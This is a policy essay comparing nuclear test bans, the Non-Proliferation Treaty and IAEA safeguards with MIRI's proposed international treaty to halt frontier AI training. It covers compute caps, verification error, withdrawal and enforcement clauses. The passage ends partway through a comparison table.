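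India blocked consensus in Geneva in August 1996, so supporters took the treaty text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. The treaty provides for a worldwide monitoring system of more than 300 stations, most of which now operate. They record seismic waves, underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The system has detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, in 2006, which released less than a kiloton. On-site inspections, which Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on, can begin only once the treaty is in force.

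The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) will enter into force when 44 named countries with nuclear technology have all ratified it, and nine have not. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position. It did not withdraw its signature. Other countries are still ratifying, and Tonga became the 179th state to do so in July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a release from the CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring system.

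Even so, the ban has had a strong effect. No country except North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. But this restraint now looks less secure. In late 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that later official statements did not make clear whether Trump meant explosions. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that both Washington and Moscow threatened to resume testing, and that Trump accused Russia and China of already doing so, which they deny. Moscow blames the United States for the treaty's condition, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The monitoring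 system is also short of money, according to *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

Experts in the 1980s worried that countries could cheat by muffling their nuclear tests, and China allegedly does this now. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to help detect such tests.

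The 1996 test ban treaty required ratification by 44 specific countries, which gave each of them a veto, and as a result it is still not in force thirty years later. MIRI's draft agreement for an AI halt largely avoids this problem by putting the United States and China in charge and letting other countries join later. A secret training run could also matter far more than a secret nuclear test, especially if training needed less computation each year. A country that has already tested hundreds of bombs would probably learn too little from one muffled explosion of less than a kiloton to upset the military balance.

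### A cap in kilotons and a cap in FLOP

The cap on testing and the proposed cap on training each set a numerical limit on a continuous quantity, mainly because the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, which exact activity is dangerous. The 150-kiloton limit shows that rivals can accept such a cap and keep to it for years, even while one accuses the other of cheating.

A government can estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed actually used and the length of the run. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers. At 50 percent utilisation, a cluster at MIRI's 16-chip limit does about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so it needs about 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. With the more precise 16-bit numbers, the chips run at half the speed and both times double.

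These estimates also have errors. If an inspector knows the chips and the dates but can only place utilisation between 30 and 50 percent, the high estimate is 1.7 times the low one. That is comparable to the uncertainty about Soviet tests, whose true yield analysts commonly placed within a factor of two of the estimate. Estimates can also be consistently too high or too low. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the computation his company uses to train its Claude models. If a treaty had been in force, a rival relying on such estimates might have accused Anthropic of violations that had not happened. The 1988 remedy of letting the other side measure from close by would also apply to data centres.

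Random measurement error is more dangerous in AI than it was in nuclear testing. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that a country could not exploit random error, because it could not predict which way the error would fall and each further violation made exposure more likely. Suppose a country tested at 225 kilotons, 50 percent above the 150-kiloton limit, and the uncertainty was a factor of two. One test would have about a one-in-eight chance of measuring below the limit, but three would have only about a one-in-500 chance of all doing so. This protection depends on the cheater needing several tests. A developer that needed only one successful run to produce a superintelligence would have to escape detection only once, so an AI cap needs more accurate measurement or a wider margin of safety than the nuclear cap did.

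### How better methods weaken a FLOP cap

The caps differ most in what their units measure. A kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, so a limit of 150 kilotons allowed the same size of explosion in 1990 as in 1974, even though designers learned to get more military use out of small warheads. A FLOP is also a fixed unit of arithmetic, but developers get more capability from it as their methods improve. Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at the 10^24 FLOP limit when a treaty takes effect will be more capable than models trained at that level today, "potentially much more".

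The rate of that improvement determines how long a fixed cap would be useful. If methods improve by a factor *g* each year, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP will need only 10^24 after log 100 / log *g* years. Earlier estimates often put *g* at around three, but Ho and colleagues put it at about six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025).

| Yearly gain from better methods | Years until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^26 today |
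|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 25 |
| 1.5 times | 11 |
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.6 |

The starting point of 10^26 is realistic. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and McCandlish says some of these advanced the frontier. If methods kept improving at the higher rate, models as capable as these would fit under MIRI's cap by mid-2029. MIRI's drafters would allow today's models to stay in use, so reaching that level again would not by itself defeat the halt. But it would use up the whole margin between the cap and the frontier, and any further gain would produce new capabilities within the rules.

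The two slower rates in the table show how much a halt would have to slow improvement in methods. MIRI's drafters think alignment might take decades. A fixed cap would keep its margin for 25 years only if improvement fell to about 20 percent a year, from the several hundred percent that Ho and colleagues estimate. The cap therefore depends on the ban on research to slow that improvement.

The other way to keep the cap effective would be to lower it as methods improve, which the draft allows its governing council to do. But to keep capability constant, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 in the same 2.6 to 4.2 years. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s can reach 10^22 in a week. For that to take two years again, the limit on unregistered hardware would have to fall a hundredfold, to about a sixth of one H100. That is roughly the capacity of a high-end gaming graphics card, so inspectors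 would need to keep track of home computers.

These calculations may overstate the problem. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. He gives the hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10 percent at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. To the extent that recent progress comes from such methods, it would carry over only partly to runs below the cap. A halt would also stop the large runs in which developers discover and test these methods. McCandlish, however, expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research, even if training runs grow little.

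Some observers already doubt that limits on computation can work. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computation, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. A commenter points out that Anthropic was speaking of most of its models, and that its strongest ones may have needed more. That is fair, but the objection still has some force for any cap set near the current frontier. Anthropic supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation in California, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish says that relying on the higher figure alone left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside the rules. MIRI's cap is ten times lower still, which only delays the problem.

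A limit could instead apply to what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks. Loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Outsiders also cannot observe loss as they can the size of a chip cluster, so a rival would have to trust the developer's figures or get access to the model.

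The closest nuclear counterpart to a falling FLOP cap is a plan that the Office of Technology Assessment outlined in 1988. The superpowers would start with a limit of 10 kilotons, build a monitoring network that could verify lower limits, and reduce the limit as they gained experience. They never tried it, and the threshold stayed at 150 kilotons from 1974 until they stopped testing altogether. The test bans therefore offer no example of rivals repeatedly tightening a numerical cap, as a FLOP limit would require.

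## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the states that stayed out or broke out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, forbids all but five of its members to own nuclear weapons, which the test bans did not do. Its 191 parties include nearly every country in the world. It is the leading example of an agreement meant to keep a powerful technology from spreading, and MIRI's drafters modelled the preamble of their AI treaty on it.

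### The terms of the bargain

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify, so a country that got the bomb later must give it up to join. The table summarises the main articles, which appear in full on the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

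| Article | Applies to | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | No transfer of nuclear weapons to anyone, and no help for other countries in making them |
| II | All other members | No making, receiving or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons |
| III | All other members; export rule for everyone | IAEA safeguards (accounting and inspection) on all nuclear material in peaceful use; exports only under safeguards |
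| IV | Everyone | An "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and a duty to share equipment and knowledge |
| VI | Everyone | Negotiations "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
| X | Everyone | Withdrawal on three months' notice |

The treaty's obligations are unequal. Only countries without the bomb must accept inspections, while Article VI requires the nuclear powers only to negotiate and sets no deadline. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. Cameron (2020) writes in *What History Can Teach*, a study of Cold War arms control, that many countries signed anyway because they valued keeping the bomb from their neighbours more than American and Soviet disarmament. He adds that Article VI helped their governments present the treaty at home as a step towards peace, which was easier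 to defend than accepting an inferior status.

Under Article IV, a member may enrich uranium or extract plutonium for civilian use, and both processes can also yield material for bombs. Carl Robichaud, who runs grant-making on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that a country can obey all the rules while "coming a screw's turn from assembling a weapon". The country can then give notice and leave under Article X, which lets it decide for itself whether "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty sets no penalty for leaving and does not require a departing country to return what it obtained as a member.

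### Why Washington and Moscow both wanted it

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union worried most about West Germany. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, thought Moscow might treat a West German move towards its own nuclear force as grounds for war. The United States also wanted to keep West Germany non-nuclear, but it had to convince the West Germans that American weapons would protect them.

China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, suggested that many other countries could build a bomb too, since the CIA considered China barely able to feed itself. A committee advising President Johnson warned that if India and Egypt also built nuclear weapons, it would be unrealistic to expect Germany not to. American officials also feared that nuclear weapons would draw the superpowers into a regional war or let smaller countries resist pressure from Washington. The Soviet Union risked losing influence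 over smaller countries in the same way.

Washington and Moscow took until late 1966 to settle their main dispute, which was over NATO. Washington had proposed a fleet of missile ships with crews from several allied countries, which would have given West Germany a share in nuclear operations. It quietly let the plan lapse. In return, Moscow accepted a West German seat on a NATO committee for nuclear planning and stopped asking for treaty language that would ban allied crews from training to deliver American bombs in wartime.

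Coe and Vaynman (2015) describe the superpowers' cooperation on the treaty as collusion. They argue that the superpowers were able to coerce the few countries that resisted because most others complied voluntarily. They trace the collusion to the trouble that earlier proliferation had caused inside each superpower's alliance. In a review published by ISSF, a forum for security historians, Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of West Germany and to the growing equality of the two arsenals. On either account, the rivals cooperated during the Vietnam War on something both considered vital. According to a 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, many other nuclear agreements also date from periods of intense distrust.

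The superpowers' agreement on the NPT is good evidence for one part of an AI halt, which is keeping the technology from other countries. The United States and China could well share an interest in doing this with frontier AI, and MIRI's draft would have them deny AI chips to any country that did not join. But the NPT did not require either superpower to give up any weapons or stop building more, so it is much weaker evidence about whether the two leaders in AI would restrain themselves.

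### The record since 1970

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today: the five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons left on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

Kennedy's figure makes the treaty look more effective than it was. It came from a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973 and expected many more to follow as costs fell. Four of the eight built it (China, Israel, India and South Africa, the last two after 1973), while Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not. The list was half right, and most of the study's error lay in expecting many more countries to follow. Forecasters of the time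 tended to assume that any country able to build a bomb would do so, and that mistake explains part of the gap between 25 and nine.

The NPT has a better record among its own members. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The second claim covers only the production of weapons, but North Korea secretly extracted plutonium while it was still a member.

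Article VI had no comparable success. For its first fifteen years or so, the treaty held back countries without the bomb while the leading nuclear powers' arsenals grew by more than half. The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect and more than 60,000 at the peak in the mid-1980s. Robichaud writes that the two superpowers had 57,000 between them when the Cold War ended. The world total has since fallen to about 12,000, mostly through agreements and decisions that came after relations between Washington and Moscow had improved.

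The parties meet every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference ended in May without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the most basic principles, according to Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also failed to agree on one. A failed review does not legally affect the treaty, which its members extended indefinitely in 1995, but it suggests that they now agree on little beyond keeping it.

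### How much the treaty itself caused

The NPT's effect is very hard to measure because countries choose whether to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* illustrates this with hypothetical members. One never wanted the bomb and loses nothing by signing. Another wants it but signs under pressure from allies, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then prevent it from building one. In a third, a new government regrets its predecessor's signature but stays in because it fears the alarm that leaving would cause. The treaty changes the behaviour of only the second and third, and outsiders cannot reliably tell them from the first because a government that wants a bomb has strong reasons to hide it.

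Of 13 statistical studies that CSIS lists, six found less proliferation among NPT members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons, and historians often disagree about when a secret programme began or ended, so recoding a few cases can change a study's result.

Countries choose whether to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so members may be countries that were less likely to seek nuclear weapons anyway. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in a 2016 study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* Using data on each country in each year, they estimated how likely a country was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances. They then matched members with non-members that were very similar on this and other measures, and compared how often each group sought nuclear weapons. The estimated probability of pursuing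 them in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members, nearly a sixfold difference.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's study is the best statistical evidence that the treaty works. It compares members with similar non-members, but it can match countries only on characteristics that researchers can observe. If members privately wanted the bomb less than their matched partners did, the study would wrongly attribute that existing difference to the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to reverse their finding, and found that it would have to be quite strong. CSIS considers their result the most credible so far but doubts that anyone will ever settle the question statistically.

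Historians tend to emphasise American power. Bell and colleagues (2023) cite research on how the United States coerced or persuaded West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to give up their programmes. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while it was still trying to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. It dropped the purchase the next year, after Washington made clear that the alliance was at stake. A dataset would show South Korea joining the treaty and then giving up its programme, although the threat to the alliance was probably the main reason it did so.

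Access to civilian technology, the other half of the bargain, may have mattered less than people usually assume. Cameron cites research by Dane Swango showing that members could keep trading with countries outside the treaty, and that the United States was reluctant either to give members extra help or to cut off important holdouts such as Brazil. If so, offering to share the benefits of safe AI, as MIRI's draft also does, would do little by itself to persuade reluctant countries to join.

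Robichaud lists several causes that reinforced one another. Security guarantees reduced the need for a bomb, while export controls and the threat of sanctions or attack made getting one harder and riskier. He thinks a fourth cause, the growing norm against having nuclear weapons, may have mattered most, since the great majority of countries decided that they did not want them. The treaty contributed to that norm and gave the other causes a legal basis. Even a treaty that only separated willing states from unwilling ones could be useful, because Kaplow (2015) argues that membership in several such institutions together reveals what a government wants.

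The evidence suggests that the treaty had a moderate effect on proliferation, along with alliances and American pressure. Alliances and outside pressure would be weaker supports for an AI halt. Washington could offer South Korea protection in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons, but no country could make the same kind of offer to the United States or China.

### Enforcement against holdouts and cheats

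The NPT has no enforcement article. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto, and individual governments can act on their own. The table lists the main cases.

| Country | Position under the treaty | What others did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined | The United States arranged for it to keep its arsenal undeclared | Has had the bomb since about 1967 |
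| India | Never joined | Tighter export controls after its 1974 test; American sanctions after the 1998 tests, later lifted | Has the bomb |
| Pakistan | Never joined | American sanctions, later lifted | Has the bomb |
| South Africa | Outside until 1991 | Sanctions, mainly over apartheid | Built six bombs, then dismantled them |
| Iraq | Member | Israeli air strike in 1981; war and disarmament by UN inspectors from 1991 | No bomb |
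| Libya | Member | Sanctions and negotiation | Gave up its programme in 2003 |
| Syria | Member | Israeli air strike in 2007 | No bomb |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 | UN sanctions | Has had the bomb since at least 2006 |
| Iran | Member | Sanctions, sabotage, air strikes | Unresolved |

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. India's test alarmed nuclear exporters into agreeing on common controls, which made a bomb harder to build for any country that tried later. But all three countries kept their weapons, and the United States eventually put its relations with each ahead of punishing it. An AI halt could not allow such exceptions for useful partners.

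North Korea first gave notice under the treaty's exit clause in March 1993, then suspended it one day before the three-month notice period ended. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), it claimed that it had already served all but one day of the notice period and owed no more. A month later, the IAEA's board declared it in further breach and referred the matter to the Security Council. The other members never issued a joint statement on whether the withdrawal was valid, and the usual count of 191 parties still includes North Korea. The Security Council imposed its main sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, and they did not persuade it to give up its nuclear weapons.

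Military force has a mixed record too. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, although Iraq was a member of the NPT. The attack delayed work at that site, but Iraq went on to run a covert weapons programme, which came to light only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Syria, by contrast, never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

Other states have tried nearly every available measure to restrain Iran's nuclear programme. The Security Council imposed sanctions several times. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. A 2015 agreement limited the programme in exchange for sanctions relief, but the United States left it in 2018, and Iran then enriched uranium well beyond the agreed limits. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's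 nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known working enrichment plants.

A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. By mid-November Iran had still not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025. The IAEA is also worried about another plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never opened to inspectors, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Iran says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead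 while it faces military threats, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

Iran remains a member of the NPT, but some of its politicians want to leave. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), from Iranian state media, quotes a senior member of parliament to that effect. Another member said in September that higher officials had ruled withdrawal out, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026). He added that Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because announcing its withdrawal earlier would hurt the country without protecting it.

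Yudkowsky and Soares count the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent for enforcing an AI ban. The strikes show that governments are willing to use force, but so far they are poor evidence that force solves the problem, because the attackers destroyed buildings and lost much of their knowledge of what remained. Perry World House judges that American and Israeli efforts to destroy the programme or negotiate an end to it have not yet succeeded. A country whose data centres were attacked might likewise expel the inspectors who knew where its other chips were.

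### Stopping the leaders

The NPT required the most of countries without nuclear weapons, many of which were not close to building them. A halt on frontier AI would require the largest sacrifice from the United States and China, whose companies lead the field. The NPT's success did not involve stopping the leading nuclear powers. Article VI, on disarmament, did concern them, but it had the least effect of any article during the Cold War.

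Advocates can reply that a halt would be fairer than the NPT, since no country has a superintelligence to keep. That removes Argentina's complaint, at least for superintelligence. But the NPT was easy for the superpowers to support because it let them keep their arsenals while limiting their competitors, and a halt would lack that feature.

MIRI's draft would also create a hierarchy, since countries outside its two-member council would give up frontier AI without a vote. The drafters expect the major powers to join only if membership serves their interests, and leave room for more seats on the council. France and China stayed out of the NPT until 1992, even though it recognised them as nuclear powers. A country capable of building frontier AI could defeat a halt by staying out for that long.

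### A single failure

The NPT can continue to restrain its other members after one of them acquires nuclear weapons, but a halt on AI would have to prevent every breakout. Scher and colleagues write that a single superintelligence built by a country outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's results suggest how demanding this standard is. If their 1.14 percent rate applied to all 186 members without nuclear weapons, about two would be pursuing the bomb in a typical year. This estimate is crude because it extends an average from a matched sample to every such member, but it fits the history of Iraq, Libya, Syria, North Korea and Iran. Most such efforts failed because building a bomb took years, which gave others time to respond. The same rate of attempts would be far more dangerous in AI if a secret project could succeed in months.

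The NPT also became effective slowly. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier", and says it took three decades and shocks such as India's test to build a stronger system. He tells people who work on AI not to despair if the first rules are weak. This is sensible advice for ordinary regulation, but it does not help a halt meant to prevent the first failure, because the shock that would persuade governments to tighten the rules might be the catastrophe itself.

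MIRI's drafters respond by making their terms stricter than the NPT's wherever it proved weak.

| | NPT | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Not to acquire the weapon, or not to help others acquire it | Also to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop others |
| Countries outside | Keep their freedom to build | Denied AI chips and subject to enforcement |
| Notice of withdrawal | Three months | Twelve months |
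| Equipment on leaving | No provision | Large chip clusters and chip-making machines removed or disabled under supervision |
| Use of force | Not authorised; the preamble recalls the UN Charter's rule against it | Authorised as a last resort |

The AI agreement's withdrawal clause is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after which it kept everything it had built as a member. A country leaving the AI agreement would have to give up the means to break it during its year of notice. Scher and colleagues admit that they find little precedent for this and that barriers to leaving are hard to maintain in practice. A government determined to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to hand over its chips first, so the clause's effectiveness depends on what other countries would do if it refused.

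They also concede that leaving chips in place shortens the time available to stop a breakout. If the world dismantled its AI chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The draft keeps them so people can keep using existing models, and relies on inspection and enforcement to compensate for the shorter response time.

### The clause on force

Article XII of the draft authorises "Protective Actions" against any country or group, inside or outside the agreement, that is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. These actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. A country that acts must have credible evidence, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It may not use the threat as a pretext for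 conquest or regime change, and it must state publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

The drafters cite Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. They acknowledge that similar treaties usually leave such threats unspoken. They spell this one out because a government may wrongly believe that a superintelligence would serve it, in which case only the expectation of being stopped would deter it. They add that governments will use force in self-defence whatever a treaty allows, so written limits may prevent some abuse.

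The clause could start the kind of war that arms control exists to prevent, and the draft itself calls these actions "escalatory". Any member may attack on its own judgement, possibly on wrong evidence, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. Outsiders have overestimated the computation behind Anthropic's models, and under this clause a similar error about a foreign laboratory might lead to an air strike. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and governments have long disagreed about whether that covers striking first.

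The draft requires a country accused of a violation to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, which gives others a reason to wait. That might be enough when the United States and China both want to stop a small country, but it would work much less well in a dispute between the two. A challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory, and the same consensus rule would apparently let it block a finding that it had cheated. The accuser would then have to choose between accepting the risk and acting alone. In 1946 Baruch proposed abolishing the veto on punishment to avoid this situation, but the Soviet Union refused.

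Every strike in the NPT's history hit a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so there is no precedent for force working against a country that does. The United States considered attacking China's programme before the 1964 test but decided not to, and nobody has attacked North Korea's since it got the bomb. The United States and China both have nuclear arsenals, so an attack by either on the other's data centres could lead to nuclear war. The threat in Article XII is therefore least believable against these two countries, which are the most likely to build a superintelligence first.

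## IAEA safeguards and their proposed equivalent for AI chips

Under MIRI's draft, a country may use force only if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Much of the evidence of nuclear cheating comes from safeguards, the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections that the IAEA uses to detect whether a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Scher and colleagues describe their proposed monitoring of AI chips as conceptually analogous to these safeguards.

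### From a country's accounts to an inspector's alarm

Every NPT member without nuclear weapons must put all its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Each plant keeps accounts of how much uranium or plutonium it holds, in what form and where, and the government sends the IAEA reports based on these accounts. The government also sends the plant's design, which the IAEA uses to choose where to measure material going in and out.

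Inspectors then visit the plant. They compare its records with the government's reports, count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, and take samples or radiation readings to check that a container's contents match its label. Cheaters have several ways to fool them, such as falsifying records, using dummy fuel assemblies, or borrowing material from another plant for the visit.

Between visits, seals and cameras preserve what the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls "continuity of knowledge". One kind of seal threads a loop of fibre-optic cable through the lid of a container and records every time the loop opens. If the seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors have much less to remeasure. A broken seal does not prove theft, but inspectors must then remeasure the contents. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals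 worldwide.

The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The figures allow for losses during manufacture. The other main number is the conversion time, the time a country would need to turn diverted material into metal bomb parts if everything else were ready.

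| Stolen material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors should detect a diversion of nuclear material in roughly the time it would take to convert the material for use in a weapon. They have therefore traditionally checked separated plutonium about once a month and natural uranium about once a year. An older edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, available from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defined this detection time as the maximum delay between a diversion and its discovery. The 2022 edition weakens this to an estimate used for planning inspections.

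### A worked material balance

At the end of an accounting period, inspectors compare the amount that the books say a plant should hold with the amount they find. The difference is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock measured at the end. Suppose a small plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 20 kg, takes in 200 kg and ships 205 kg. According to its records, 15 kg should remain. If the staff measure 13 kg, the MUF is 2 kg.

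The missing 2 kg may be only measurement error. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1 percent at plants of this kind, or 2 kg on the 200 kg that passed through. If inspectors investigated any shortfall above 1.645 standard errors, here 3.3 kg, they would not investigate this one. They would have a false alarm about one year in twenty at a plant where nothing had been stolen. If someone had stolen 8 kg, the measured shortfall would exceed 3.3 kg about 99 times in 100.

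The same rule works much less well at a larger plant, because the error grows with the amount of plutonium handled while a bomb still takes 8 kg.

| Plutonium handled in a year | Standard error | Shortfall that triggers an investigation | Chance of catching an 8 kg theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 2 kg | 3.3 kg | 99% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 13 kg | 26% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 132 kg | 6% |

Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If inspectors drew up a material balance there only once a year, they would be barely more likely to detect the theft of a bomb's worth of plutonium than to raise a false alarm when none was missing. Inspectors at large plants therefore draw up balances more often, so that less material passes through in each period, and use cameras and seals to monitor the routes by which plutonium could leave.

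### Iraq, North Korea and the slow reform of safeguards

Until 1991 the IAEA mostly checked that countries had declared their nuclear material correctly, and did little to find out whether they had declared all of it. Inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium in other buildings on the site and at secret plants elsewhere. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the inspected fuel itself. The Gulf War stopped this work, and inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council uncovered the whole programme later in 1991. The IAEA had always had a legal right to request "special inspections" of undeclared places, but had never used it to look for a hidden programme.

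North Korea was the first test of a more suspicious approach. It joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992, years after the deadline. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples to check. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so chemists can work out when a sample was last purified. The samples pointed to at least three separations over several years, and the plutonium did not match the waste the process should have left behind. North Korea had therefore probably made more plutonium than it admitted.

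In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding hidden waste. North Korea refused and announced it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the agency's Board of Governors voted 28 to 2 to report North Korea to the Security Council. Inspectors had caught the country's false declaration within a year of their first visit, but it still tested a bomb in 2006.

The reforms took much longer than the discoveries that prompted them. In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, named for its goal of producing proposals within two years. Some measures fell within the agency's existing powers, but the rest required new ones, and in 1997 member countries agreed on a model text for granting them, the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts the protocol must also report on activities such as uranium mining, nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors may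 visit places where the country has declared no nuclear material, often at 24 hours' notice.

Each country decides whether to accept the protocol. By about 2021 it was in force in 136 countries, a little over two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA. In 1999, eight years after the discoveries in Iraq, the agency concluded for the first time that all of a country's nuclear material, declared or not, was in peaceful use. In the early 2000s it also began to replace standard rules for each type of plant with a plan for each country, and it was still working out this change in 2014.

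A halt on AI could not tolerate delays this long. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about 700-fold in six years, the time between Iraq's exposure and the text of the Additional Protocol. MIRI's proposed ban on research would slow that improvement, but inspectors would still need the right to visit undeclared places from the first day, and the draft provides for challenge inspections.

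### The same steps applied to chips

MIRI's draft has a counterpart to nearly every part of safeguards, and most are stricter than the original.

| Step | IAEA safeguards | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
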